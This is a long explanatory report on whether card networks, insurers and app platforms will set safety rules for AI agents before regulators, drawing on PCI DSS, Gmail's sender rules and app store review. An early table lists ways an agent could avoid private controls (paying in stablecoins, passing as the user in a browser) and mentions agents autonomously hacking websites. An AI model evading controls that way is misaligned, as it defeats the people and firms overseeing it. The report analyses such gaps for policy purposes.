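# Will payment networks, insurers and platforms set safety rules for AI agents before regulators and standards bodies do?

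## What would it mean for private companies to set AI safety rules first?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, browsing or running software, with little or no human approval of each step. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents could already work alone for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Agents can also do these things badly or for criminals, so somebody will end up deciding what agents may do and what precautions their builders and users must take.

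In several older industries, private companies set rules before governments and standards bodies did. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks wrote the rules for protecting card data (PCI DSS), Apple and Google decide which apps may enter their stores, and insurers have made cover against hacking depend on the customer's precautions. Each of these companies owns a control point, a service that others need and cannot easily replace, so it can set conditions for access. Card networks, insurers and platforms now hold similar positions over AI agents. They could well write the first binding rules for agents without protecting anyone but themselves, so it matters what the rules cover as well as who writes them.

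### Private rules, formal standards and regulation

A private rule is a requirement that a company imposes, by contract or technical control, on those who use its service. A formal standard is a specification adopted by a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, or NIST. Regulation comes from the state, which can punish those who break it.

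In everyday speech, "standard" covers all of this, but its legal meaning is narrower. European Union law defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". A formal standard therefore becomes binding only when a contract, statute or regulator requires compliance.

Private companies can also set a de facto standard, a rule that most of an industry follows although no law requires it. Mueller and Yoo (2025) note in *Taking Standards Seriously* that most standards are deliberated in a standards body, but that one firm's design can become a standard because the market accepts it. Their example is CUDA, the chip-maker Nvidia's computing platform, which was at one point almost indispensable for training advanced AI models.

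### An everyday example: bulk email

Email has never had a reliable built-in check that a message comes from the address it displays. DMARC, one of the checks engineers added later, compares the visible sender with the domain that authorised the message, and lets the domain's owner tell receivers how to treat a mismatch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published DMARC in 2015, but only as an "Informational" document. According to Misle (2026), an engineer at the email security firm Red Sift, adoption stayed more or less optional.

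In October 2023 Google announced that, from February 2024, anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints under a threshold (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). In the same announcement, a Yahoo director hoped to make the changes "the new industry standard".

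Google imposed its rules for bulk email senders without legislation or new contracts, by controlling whether Gmail delivers their messages. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a message that fails authentication triggers an error code identifying the fault, and Gmail has stepped up enforcement since November 2025 with temporary and permanent rejections. A sender that crosses the 5,000-message threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Microsoft adopted nearly the same terms for Outlook.com and Hotmail, including the 5,000-message threshold. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* explains the "Access denied" notice that noncompliant senders receive. A business that wants to reach its customers by email now has little practical choice but to comply, which makes these private rules a de facto standard.

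Google had been requiring DMARC records for more than two years before DMARC became a formal standard. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that a revised DMARC moved to the IETF's Standards Track on 20 May 2026, after development that began in earnest around 2019. The core document, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Levine and Herr, 2026), is a Proposed Standard.

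Before Gmail set its rules, the US CAN-SPAM Act already forbade false sender information and gave recipients a right to opt out. The FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces the Act, puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per email. The Act allows ten business days to honour an opt-out, while Google asks for two. But Gmail is strict mainly about requirements that software can check. It may bounce a message that fails authentication, while a sender who is slow to process opt-outs only loses access to Google's help with delivery problems. Google added a working test and an immediate consequence to the law's ban on false sender information.

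### The three levers

A card payment involves the buyer's bank (the issuer), the seller's bank (the acquirer) and the network that connects them. The network's rules bind the banks, and the acquirer passes those rules on to the merchant by contract. Visa leaves some security details and competitive information out of its published rules, and refers merchants to their agreement with the acquirer for additional requirements. A network or bank can refuse a transaction or charge more for it. *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com, lists a charge of $8 for each disputed or reportedly fraudulent transaction once a merchant's ratio of such transactions becomes "excessive". Visa (2025) scheduled that threshold to fall to 1.5% in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region on 1 April 2026. At that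 threshold, a merchant with 100,000 card sales a month could owe about $12,000 for the month (1,500 × $8).

An insurer can refuse cover, raise its price, attach conditions or write an exclusion, a clause that removes one kind of loss from the policy. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how powerful the loss of cover can be. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian crude from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. Refusing cover stops an activity only where a port, a customer or a statute requires insurance, because a firm can otherwise operate without it.

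A platform can enforce its rules by denying access. An app store can reject an app, a website can block a visitor, and a mailbox provider can bounce a message. Platforms can often do this through software alone, without any prior agreement with the party they turn away.

### Which of an agent's acts need somebody's permission

Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets entry conditions for its catalogue of 30 widely used products rather than trying to settle the definition. A system had to do most of a task without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in the world rather than only converse, and handle loosely specified instructions. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a browser or device, and thirteen automate office workflows.

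The clearest example of a control point for AI agents is the payment step in shopping. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes an agent that searches several platforms, watches prices, handles checkout and pays within limits the customer has set. Card networks are replacing the card number with a single-purpose token for the agent, and some payment models accept only registered agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues that payments suit this kind of control because they are concentrated in a few firms that can see and block transactions. Withdrawing payment access could therefore serve as a de facto "kill switch".

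That only works while the agent uses those firms. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law-firm analysis, points to x402, a protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. It lets an agent pay in stablecoins (digital tokens that track an ordinary currency) without a card network or chargebacks, the reversals cardholders can seek when they dispute a payment. Denton counters that most procurement and hiring still runs through regulated finance, and that intervention is still possible where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. The other ways of enforcing private rules also have gaps.

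| What the agent does | Who can refuse | How it might avoid the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by card | Network, issuer or acquirer | Pay in stablecoins |
| Logs in to a shop or account | The site's owner | Act through the user's own browser and pass as the user |
| Reaches users through an app store | The store's owner | Offer a website or a direct download |
| Works for a firm that wants liability cover | The insurer | The firm goes uninsured |
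| Runs code on its owner's machine, or breaks into a stranger's | None of these companies | No need to |

The last row is difficult because agents can do some harm directly, without a merchant account. Staufer and colleagues give the example of autonomously hacking websites. Payment controls might still catch some of the preparation, since an agent may need to rent computing power or, as Denton suggests, hire people. But the three levers bear most directly on commerce, and much of what worries safety researchers happens outside it.

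### What counts as "first"

Claims about who got there first often run together four milestones:

1. Somebody writes a rule.
2. The rule binds someone, who loses something by ignoring it.
3. Somebody checks compliance.
4. The law adopts the rule or displaces it.

Google wrote its rule for bulk email in October 2023. The rule took effect in February 2024 with automatic checks, though the heavier rejections didn't begin until late 2025. US law has neither adopted nor displaced the rule. In fire safety, by contrast, state and local governments almost always enact the model codes drafted by the National Fire Protection Association, which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896, according to CSIS. The codes have no legal force until then.

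Rules for AI agents are at an earlier stage. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that Visa requires providers of agent payments to register with the network and verify the user's instruction. That rule exists and binds providers that want to use Visa, but this does not show how well anyone checks compliance. Forkast's *The Industry Builds Its Own Regulator* (2026) covers the launch on 4 August 2026 of the Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum, an industry body that intends to set rules for agent commerce. The headline is premature because launching a forum does not meet any of the four milestones.

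A law can be passed early and still fit AI agents poorly. The EU's AI Act is in place, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that it governs models and systems as discrete products with identifiable risks, whereas an agent's risks often appear when somebody gives it new tools or puts it in a new setting. The paper recommends looking at the tools, permissions and interfaces available to an agent, many of which private companies control.

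### Two tests for any private rule

A rule passes the harm test if it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) states the test precisely for insurers; Trout works for one that specialises in AI. The baseline is the care a firm would take under market pressure, legal liability and self-interest alone. Insurance lowers that care because someone else now bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. The insurer's deductibles, inspections and conditions raise it again. Insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect" only if these measures add more care than the cover removed. The baseline matters as much for cards and app stores, where losses may fall after a new rule for other reasons, or because criminals have moved to easier targets.

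The email rule shows how easily one can mistake compliance for results. Kumaran reported that Gmail's earlier requirement for senders to use some form of authentication cut the unauthenticated messages users received by 75%. For the bulk-sender rule, tech360.tv relays Google's figures of a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages and 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. These figures are strong evidence that senders complied, but they do not measure fraud, and fraudsters can authenticate their own domains.

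The outsider test is whether a rule covers harm to third parties, meaning people outside the contract through which the company imposes it, or only the company's own losses. Suppose an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, an example from FBT Gibbons. The buyer, the seller and their banks may dispute who pays, but all of them are part of the card system. If the agent instead damages a stranger's server while running an errand, the stranger is outside that system. Liability insurance partly passes the test, since the insurer pays for harm its customer does to others, but only up to the policy limit and only where the law holds the customer responsible. Gmail's rule does fairly well. It mainly protects Google's own users, but it also helps companies that fraudsters impersonate, whether or not those companies deal with Google.

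### Why expect private rules first, and why worry about them

The usual argument for letting private companies set rules first is that they move faster. Google gave bulk senders four months' notice, while the IETF's revision of DMARC took more than six years. A CSIS paper makes a similar claim about cybersecurity. It says that Congress debated legislation from the mid-1990s into the 2020s and passed laws for particular sectors, while insurers' requirements determined what companies did in practice. Insurers may have moved faster than Congress, but they were still slow. The same paper estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and adds that the market never built the means to verify what customers told it.

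Private firms also know the technology better. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption scheme of the 1990s with built-in access for law enforcement. The government abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher exposed serious flaws. Mueller and Yoo favour voluntary standards from open bodies with many kinds of participant, so their argument only partly supports rules written by a single company, which may have the expertise but need not consult anyone else.

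Existing contracts may help private companies set rules first. A card network can add a rule for AI agents to a rulebook that already binds banks around the world, without first setting up a regulatory agency. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) accordingly treats firms that sell assurance and similar services as already acting as private regulators.

CSIS concedes that insurers answer to no electorate and have no duty to weigh public interests beyond their own losses. They may also be poor at checking safety. Trout collects criticisms of insurers for underpricing risk to win customers, or for encouraging box-ticking and the hiding of information. Agents are especially hard to check because little safety information about them is public. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and found agent-specific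 safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products. Insurers and networks can demand private evidence, but they have to know what to ask for.

Private companies also lack a public mandate to set these rules. The public did not vote for Visa's rulebook and cannot read all of it. But governments can supply a mandate, and in payments they already have. Denton points out that money-laundering and sanctions laws require banks and card networks to monitor transactions and block illegal ones. He suggests that similar duties could extend to agents, starting with compulsory registration of the wallets they control. Private companies would still block transactions, but under a rule written by a government.

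## How did card networks come to regulate data security, and did it work?

When card networks began writing security rules for merchants around 2000, US law had long protected cardholders from most of the cost of fraud. In 1970, Congress capped a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. For debit cards, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 set the cap at $50 if the holder reports a lost card within two business days, and $500 if they report it later. A holder who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

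The networks' rules divided the remaining fraud losses between banks and merchants. The bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a shop, and the merchant usually bore it when a criminal typed a stolen number into a website. A retailer that stored card numbers carelessly could therefore cause losses at hundreds of banks it had no contract with.

Few laws specified how a retailer should protect card numbers. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial institutions to safeguard customer information, but it did not cover ordinary shops. The FTC could pursue a careless company for unfair or deceptive practices, but usually did so after the damage was done. California's breach-notification law, in force from July 2003, required companies to tell residents when someone had taken their unencrypted personal data, and by 2018 every state had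 a similar law. These laws made breaches public and later helped to create demand for cyber insurance, but they largely let companies choose their own precautions.

### From five programmes to one standard

Visa made its Cardholder Information Security Program mandatory in June 2001. Mastercard had a programme called Site Data Protection, and American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB each had their own. A shop that accepted all five brands faced five overlapping sets of rules. In December 2004 the networks aligned their rules in the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In September 2006 the five companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard.

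The council writes the standard and approves the firms that check compliance, but it does not punish anyone. According to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data*, Visa manages all enforcement on its network. PCI DSS has become a de facto standard because few sellers can do without card payments.

### What the standard requires

The twelve main requirements have covered roughly the same subjects since 2004. After the bank approves a payment, a merchant must not keep the card's security code or the full contents of its magnetic stripe, even encrypted. A thief could copy the stripe data onto a blank card and use it in a shop. The merchant must also make stored card numbers unreadable to an intruder, encrypt numbers that cross public networks, replace default passwords, limit access to staff who need it, and test its defences regularly. *Security Certification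 in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) counts 79 detailed items under the twelve headings.

The first requirement used to call for a firewall, a filter between a company's network and the internet. Version 4.0, published in 2022, calls instead for "network security controls", a broader term that also suits cloud services. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Now is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* counts 64 new requirements in this version, 51 of which took effect only on 31 March 2025. For example, the minimum password length rose from seven characters to twelve. Merchants can also meet many requirements with their own method if an assessor confirms that it achieves the stated objective. The council issued minor corrections in June 2024 as version 4.0.1.

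Version 4.0 added a requirement that merchants keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages and authorise each one, in response to a newer kind of theft. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) explains that attackers now plant malicious code in the outside scripts that web shops load into their pages, and copy card details as customers type them. Even a merchant that stores no card numbers can have its customers' card details stolen this way.

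### How the networks enforce it

Visa has no direct contract with most shops, so it enforces the rules through their banks, known as acquirers. Each acquirer must make sure that its merchants comply and collect the evidence. The largest merchants, with more than six million transactions a year, need an on-site audit by a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm approved by the council. According to Rahaman and colleagues, most online merchants instead fill in a questionnaire about their own practices and pass a quarterly remote scan by an Approved Scanning Vendor. Merchants pay the assessors and scanning vendors that check them.

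If a merchant doesn't meet the data security rules, Visa can charge the merchant's card-processing bank, called the acquirer, a "non-compliance assessment", which is in effect a fine. Visa forbids the acquirer to tell the merchant that Visa imposed the fine on the merchant, but the acquirer can recover the money under its own contract with the merchant. It can also close the merchant's account, so the merchant can no longer take cards through that bank.

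The networks can cut off a payment processor too. In June 2005, news broke that thieves had stolen 40 million card numbers from CardSystems, a company that processed payments for merchants. CardSystems had kept unencrypted data that its contracts required it to delete. Visa and American Express dropped it as a processor, and another company bought it in December. The FTC settled its own charges against CardSystems in February 2006, after the networks had acted.

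Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026) sets out rules for handling suspected breaches, which took effect on 25 June 2026. A company that suspects a breach must report it to Visa within three calendar days. Visa can then order the company to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list within five business days. The investigator must not have worked for the company in the previous three years, and reports directly to Visa. If the company breaks these rules, Visa can fine its bank up to $100,000 per incident, although fines start at $5,000 where the merchant handles fewer than 100,000 transactions a year. For larger companies, an investigation that takes more than four months can cost a further $10,000 a month.

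These powers give Visa access to evidence that outsiders rarely see. Visa may also waive its fines if the investigation finds no sign that the company was breaking PCI DSS before or during the breach, which gives companies a reason to comply.

### What the states took from the standard

US states began to legislate on card data about three years after the networks agreed on their standard. Minnesota acted first, in 2007. Its Plastic Card Security Act wrote the standard's ban on keeping security codes and magnetic-stripe data into law, with a short grace period for debit transactions that use a PIN. A company that breaks the ban and then suffers a breach must repay the banks' reasonable costs, such as issuing new cards.

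Nevada went further in 2009 by requiring businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of PCI DSS. The law also protects compliant businesses from damages after a breach, unless they were grossly negligent or acted deliberately. When the council issues a new version, Nevada's legal requirements change without a vote in the legislature.

Washington State passed a law in 2010 that makes large merchants and processors pay for replacement cards if their lack of reasonable care causes a breach. A company is not liable if it had encrypted the data or if it had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year. No federal law requires compliance with the standard, and of the three state laws, only Nevada's does, although Rahaman and colleagues describe all three as requiring it.

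### How many merchants comply

The networks' pressure on large merchants raised reported compliance. According to a Visa announcement carried by insideARM, about 12% of the largest US merchants had proved their compliance in March 2006, and 77% had by the end of 2007. Visa credited its financial incentives, education and fines. Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015) gives 95% for this group in June 2015 and 93% for the next tier down. It also reports that every merchant in both tiers had confirmed that it stored no prohibited data, which reduced what a thief could steal if the confirmations were accurate.

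Compliance was lower among small merchants. Visa counted about five million of them in 2015, handling 32% of its US transactions, and described their compliance only as "moderate". An unnamed executive quoted earlier by Digital Transactions, a trade magazine, said fewer than 10% had proof of compliance.

Many companies also let some precautions lapse after passing an annual assessment. Verizon, whose security consultants assess companies against PCI DSS, examines interim assessments done before the final annual one, at companies that had nearly all passed a previous assessment. Security Management's *Payment Problems* reports that the share still meeting every requirement at the interim check peaked at 55.4% in 2016 and fell to 27.9% in 2019. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) reports a recovery to 43.4% in 2020.

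About half of that recovery came from a change in the sample. The Asia-Pacific region, where about 85% of companies complied fully, grew from 9.3% to 23% of Verizon's data. If those percentages reflect the number of companies, full compliance elsewhere rose from about 22% to 31%. But full compliance is a strict measure, because a company fails if it lacks a single control. The average company in 2020 lacked only 4% of the required controls. Companies did worst at regularly testing their security, as they had for more than ten years.

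Verizon found that fewer than half of companies stayed fully compliant under version 3.2.1, which was in effect until March 2024. It described a "fire and forget" approach, in which companies installed controls without checking whether they kept working. Verizon wrote that it was too early to judge whether version 4.0 would do better.

### Breaches at certified firms

In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, a large US payment processor, disclosed that intruders had been inside its network. Prosecutors later said more than 130 million card numbers had been stolen. Heartland had passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008. Visa removed it from the list of compliant providers in March 2009 and restored it after Heartland passed a new assessment. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to compensate banks that had issued Visa cards.

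Target, the US retail chain, was certified as meeting the card standard in September 2013. Within about two months, attackers used a refrigeration contractor's login to enter its network and installed software on the tills that copied data from customers' cards. They took 40 million card numbers, as well as names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses belonging to as many as 70 million people. The standard did little to protect those contact details, because it covers them only when they are stored with card data.

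Visa said in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant with the standard at the time of its breach. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because a forensic investigator who searches a breached company for a missing control will usually find one. In most of the years for which Verizon has published figures, about half or more of the companies it checked lacked at least one required control, whether or not they had been attacked.

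Verizon made a more informative comparison, between companies that suffered breaches and companies that did not. Violino (2015) reported that the breached companies tended to comply with fewer of the standard's controls than average. This is consistent with the controls helping, but careful companies may both comply more and have better security for other reasons. Investigators also probably look harder after a breach than an assessor does in a normal year. The evidence does not show how many breaches PCI DSS prevented, so the standard's result on the harm test remains uncertain.

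### Testing the scanners

Heartland and Target were large enough to need on-site audits, but most merchants rely on remote scans. Rahaman and colleagues tested how well these scans work by building a working online shop with a dummy payment system and planting 35 security flaws in it. Twenty-nine of the flaws were detectable from outside, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before receiving a certificate.

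The researchers then ordered scans as ordinary customers. They had picked eight scanning services but dropped two that would not quote a price. Of the remaining six, four had the council's approval and two sold PCI scans without it. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the service required, then ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
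|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Scanners 1 and 4 charged very different prices but gave identical results, because the cheaper service used the other's technology. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a fix, although the council's guidelines treat it as an automatic failure. None found either of the two planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker run database commands by typing them into a form such as a login box. Heartland's attackers had broken in this way.

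Some of these flaws are hard to find from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners did little better. That difficulty does not excuse the scanners that found a flaw and issued the certificate anyway. Rahaman and colleagues point to incentives, because a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. The sample was small, and the researchers picked approved services that looked reputable and that they could afford, so the numbers do not give an industry average.

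The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping sites, using 17 tests that would not disrupt them. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. That figure depends heavily on one test, which found that 63% of sites loaded outside scripts without checking whether anyone had altered them. Other faults were rarer, with 14% of sites sending sensitive information without encryption and 5% leaving a database port open. The researchers assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require one, but could not confirm this for each site.

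The questionnaires are even harder to check than the scans. The longest version for merchants has 340 questions, and the researchers counted only 31 whose answers a scanner could verify. They found no direct legal penalty for answering falsely. The network might fine a merchant, but only if a breach exposed the problem.

The council told the researchers that it had passed their paper to the companies that run its tests for scanners, and that it regularly warns scanning firms or removes them from its list after customers complain. Complaints are a poor safeguard because a merchant that receives an easy pass has little reason to complain.

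### The chip-card liability shift

The networks tried a different method against counterfeit cards. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy, whereas a chip produces a new code for every payment. Chips were common in Europe long before US banks and shops adopted them. Banks and shops each had reason to wait for the other, since a chip card is no safer in a shop that can read only the stripe.

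From 1 October 2015, the major networks moved the cost of counterfeit fraud in US shops to whichever side had not adopted chips. If a criminal copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a terminal without a chip reader, the acquirer bore the loss and could pass it to the merchant. The issuing bank bore the loss if its card had no chip or if both sides had upgraded. The networks eventually gave petrol stations, where new equipment was expensive, until April 2021.

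The liability shift needed no questionnaire, scanner or annual audit because each transaction record shows whether the card had a chip and how the terminal read it. The networks could use that record to assign losses case by case. A shop could decline to upgrade and accept the risk. The networks could observe chip use directly, unlike most of the safeguards PCI DSS requires.

Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at US merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This comparison somewhat overstates the policy's effect, because criminals could take copied cards to shops that had not upgraded. The Federal Reserve's payments study, which covered all merchants, found that fraud on in-person card payments fell by 21%, from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016.

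Over the same year, fraud on remote card payments, mainly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so total card fraud went up. Some of the remote increase would have happened anyway, because US online retail sales grew by about 15% in 2016. If remote fraud had grown at the same rate, it would have risen by about $0.5 billion instead of $1.17 billion. The extra $0.66 billion is close to the $0.77 billion fall in shops, which suggests that much of the fraud moved from shops to remote payments. This is a rough estimate because one year of data is not enough to distinguish criminals who switched from those who were already turning to online fraud.

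Fraud has kept changing since. In its spring threats report, Visa (2026) described scams, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or details, as a primary threat. It identified nearly $1 billion in attempted scam fraud in the second half of 2025. Chips and well-protected databases don't stop a customer who has been deceived into paying.

### Who pays for the rules

Merchants have long complained that the networks use security rules to shift costs onto them. At a congressional hearing in March 2009, David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, which represents US retailers, argued that PCI DSS served largely to move risk away from banks and card companies. He said retailers had spent more than $1 billion on compliance, while the card system's dispute procedures still led them to keep card numbers. The merchants had a point about the system's design, because a card number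 worked almost like a password that customers gave to every shop, and only the networks and banks could change that.

In 2010, thieves attacked the payment system of the shoe retailer Genesco. Visa itself decided what was owed and charged Genesco's two acquirers more than $13 million in fines and compensation for issuers. The acquirers then collected the money from Genesco, although Visa's decision was not addressed to it. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that Visa had no proof that a violation of PCI DSS had led to the theft of card data.

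The liability shift produced a similar dispute. In 2016 a Florida grocer, B&R Supermarket, brought an antitrust case on behalf of merchants that had bought chip terminals that the payment industry had not yet certified. These merchants were paying for counterfeit fraud even though they had done what the networks asked. The networks eventually settled.

The networks reply that security is a shared responsibility, and point out that issuers pay for fraud and replacement cards when a merchant loses data. This is a reasonable argument for charging careless merchants, who can prevent such losses, but a weaker one for charging merchants that followed the rules. Visa announced the US liability shift for chip cards in August 2011, four years before it took effect, and a merchant with a working chip terminal did not bear the counterfeit losses. Visa also excuses eligible merchants from proving their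 PCI DSS compliance each year if at least 75% of their transactions come through chip terminals or certain other secure systems, although they must still comply. In 2016, after merchants protested about the large number of chargebacks, Visa stopped issuers from passing on counterfeit losses below $25 and limited the number they could pass on for each card account.

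## How well does app store review keep harmful software out?

Card networks leave most of the checking to banks, paid assessors and the merchants themselves, but Apple and Google inspect apps directly before customers can install them from the App Store or Google Play. In most countries iPhone owners can get ordinary apps only from Apple's store, so a developer whose app fails review has few ways to reach them other than a website. Android phones accept apps from other sources, which gives Google less power over developers.

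### How an app gets into a store

Developers first have to identify themselves. In 2025, Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrolments that it considered fraudulent, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google verifies developers on Google Play, and announced that it would open verification in 2026 to developers who distribute Android apps elsewhere.

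The developer then submits a finished app. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a working login or demo for the reviewer, live servers and a specific description of every new feature. Software scans the app for malware, compares it with other apps and flags suspicious changes in updates, and human reviewers examine it too. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and uses generative AI to help its reviewers find malicious patterns.

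When Apple rejects an app, it cites the guideline at issue. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Both companies can also remove an app after publication and close the developer's account.

### What the companies' own figures show

Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It approved about 387,000 submissions after an earlier rejection. These figures count submissions, and one app may go through review many times.

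The section names in Apple's guidelines are a poor guide to the purpose of the rules in them. The ban on malware comes under "Performance", along with the rules on crashes and unfinished apps, and the privacy rules come under "Legal". Apple cited the "Safety" section in 151,159 rejections, about 7% of the total, and cited Performance nearly nine times as often. It separately reports more than 443,000 rejections for privacy violations.

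Apple also removed 166,899 apps that were already in the store. It attributed 90,608 removals to fraud and 72,271 to a clean-up of outdated apps. It removed 360 for sexual content and 241 for breaking the rules on user-generated content. Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 of the apps, fewer than 2%. Apple says this is because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent, but the number would also be low if the appeals process rarely corrected mistakes.

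Google stopped 1.75 million apps that broke its policies from reaching Google Play in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google says its defences now deter people from submitting such apps. Honest developers may also have fixed more mistakes before submitting, because Google expanded the checks they can run beforehand. The count would also fall if Google detected a smaller share of the bad apps.

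Neither company publishes the most important figures, which are how many harmful apps got through review and how much damage they did. Some of Apple's figures give a partial view. In 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and had then changed to defraud people. PPC Land reports, citing a filing required by the EU's Digital Services Act, that advertisements Apple later removed from the App Store had already received 12.3 million impressions in the first half of 2026.

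Google found more than 27 million new malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025. This suggests that its store is much safer than the alternatives, although Google did the measuring, and criminals can inflate the count by producing thousands of slightly different copies of one malicious app. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* points out that nobody audits Apple's or Google's fraud statistics and that the companies use different methods, so the figures can't be used to rank the two stores.

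### Safety rules and commercial rules in one rulebook

Apple's guidelines protect customers from malicious code, but they also protect Apple's income. The table sorts some clauses from the February 2026 version by purpose. The last column shows which clauses also apply in notarisation, the shorter review that Apple gives iPhone apps offered outside the App Store in the EU and Japan.

| Main purpose | Clause | What Apple requires | Applies outside the store? |
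|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.5.2 | Apps may not download code that changes what they do | Yes |
| Privacy | 5.1.2(i) | Developers need permission to share personal data | Yes |
| Physical safety | 1.4.1 | Health apps must support their claims of accuracy | Yes |
| Content | 1.1.4 | No pornography | No |
| Store revenue | 3.1.1 | Apps must sell digital features through Apple's payment system | No |

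Apple takes a commission, traditionally up to 30%, on purchases made through its payment system. None of the clauses in the "Business" section applies outside the store, which suggests that Apple does not consider them necessary for security. However, Apple also bars notarised apps from charging for access to built-in features such as the camera, so the division between commercial and security rules is not exact.

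Some of Apple's clauses serve both safety and commercial purposes. Clause 2.5.2 restricts code that arrives after approval, which a reviewer cannot inspect. This closes a security gap, but it also prevents an app from turning into a rival store. Clause 4.7.1 covers chatbots and small games offered inside another app, which must follow the privacy rules, filter objectionable material and use Apple's payment system. Apple can reject the app for failing any of these conditions. Apple separates safety rules from commercial ones more clearly for bug fixes to existing apps, which it allows despite a guideline violation unless the violation raises a legal or safety issue.

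### What outsiders have found

In *Jekyll on iOS* (2013), researchers at Georgia Tech submitted an app for Apple's review that looked harmless but contained deliberate weaknesses. After Apple approved it, they exploited those weaknesses remotely to make the app do things the reviewers had never seen. This proved that a skilled attacker could get past a one-time inspection, although a test of a single app cannot show how often this happens.

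Since late 2020, Apple has labeled each app with the data it collects, but developers fill in these privacy labels themselves. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford examined 1,759 iPhone apps. About two thirds of the apps that claimed to collect no data contacted a known tracking domain when first opened.

High-earning apps can be scams too. In 2021 the Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in the App Store and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. Those apps had taken an estimated $48 million from customers, and Apple had collected a commission on their sales.

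The most detailed tests from 2026 concern "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude or sexual images of real people. Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibit them. The Tech Transparency Project tested both stores for *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). Its investigators created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two in each store, and turned on parental controls for one account in each store. They entered 14 search terms, from "nudify" to "AI photo editor", then downloaded the first 15 apps from each search and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

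Apple and Google blocked searches for the most obvious terms, but the boy's accounts could still reach 135 apps that would undress someone or put them in a sexual video. Parental controls did not prevent this, because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. Some of the apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google removed them from the stores.

The 135 apps together had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals greatly overstate the abuse if they include general photo and video tools that most people use for other things. The investigators looked for such apps deliberately, so they did not measure how common they are in the stores as a whole. They showed that a teenager could find them with a few ordinary searches in two stores that claim to review every app.

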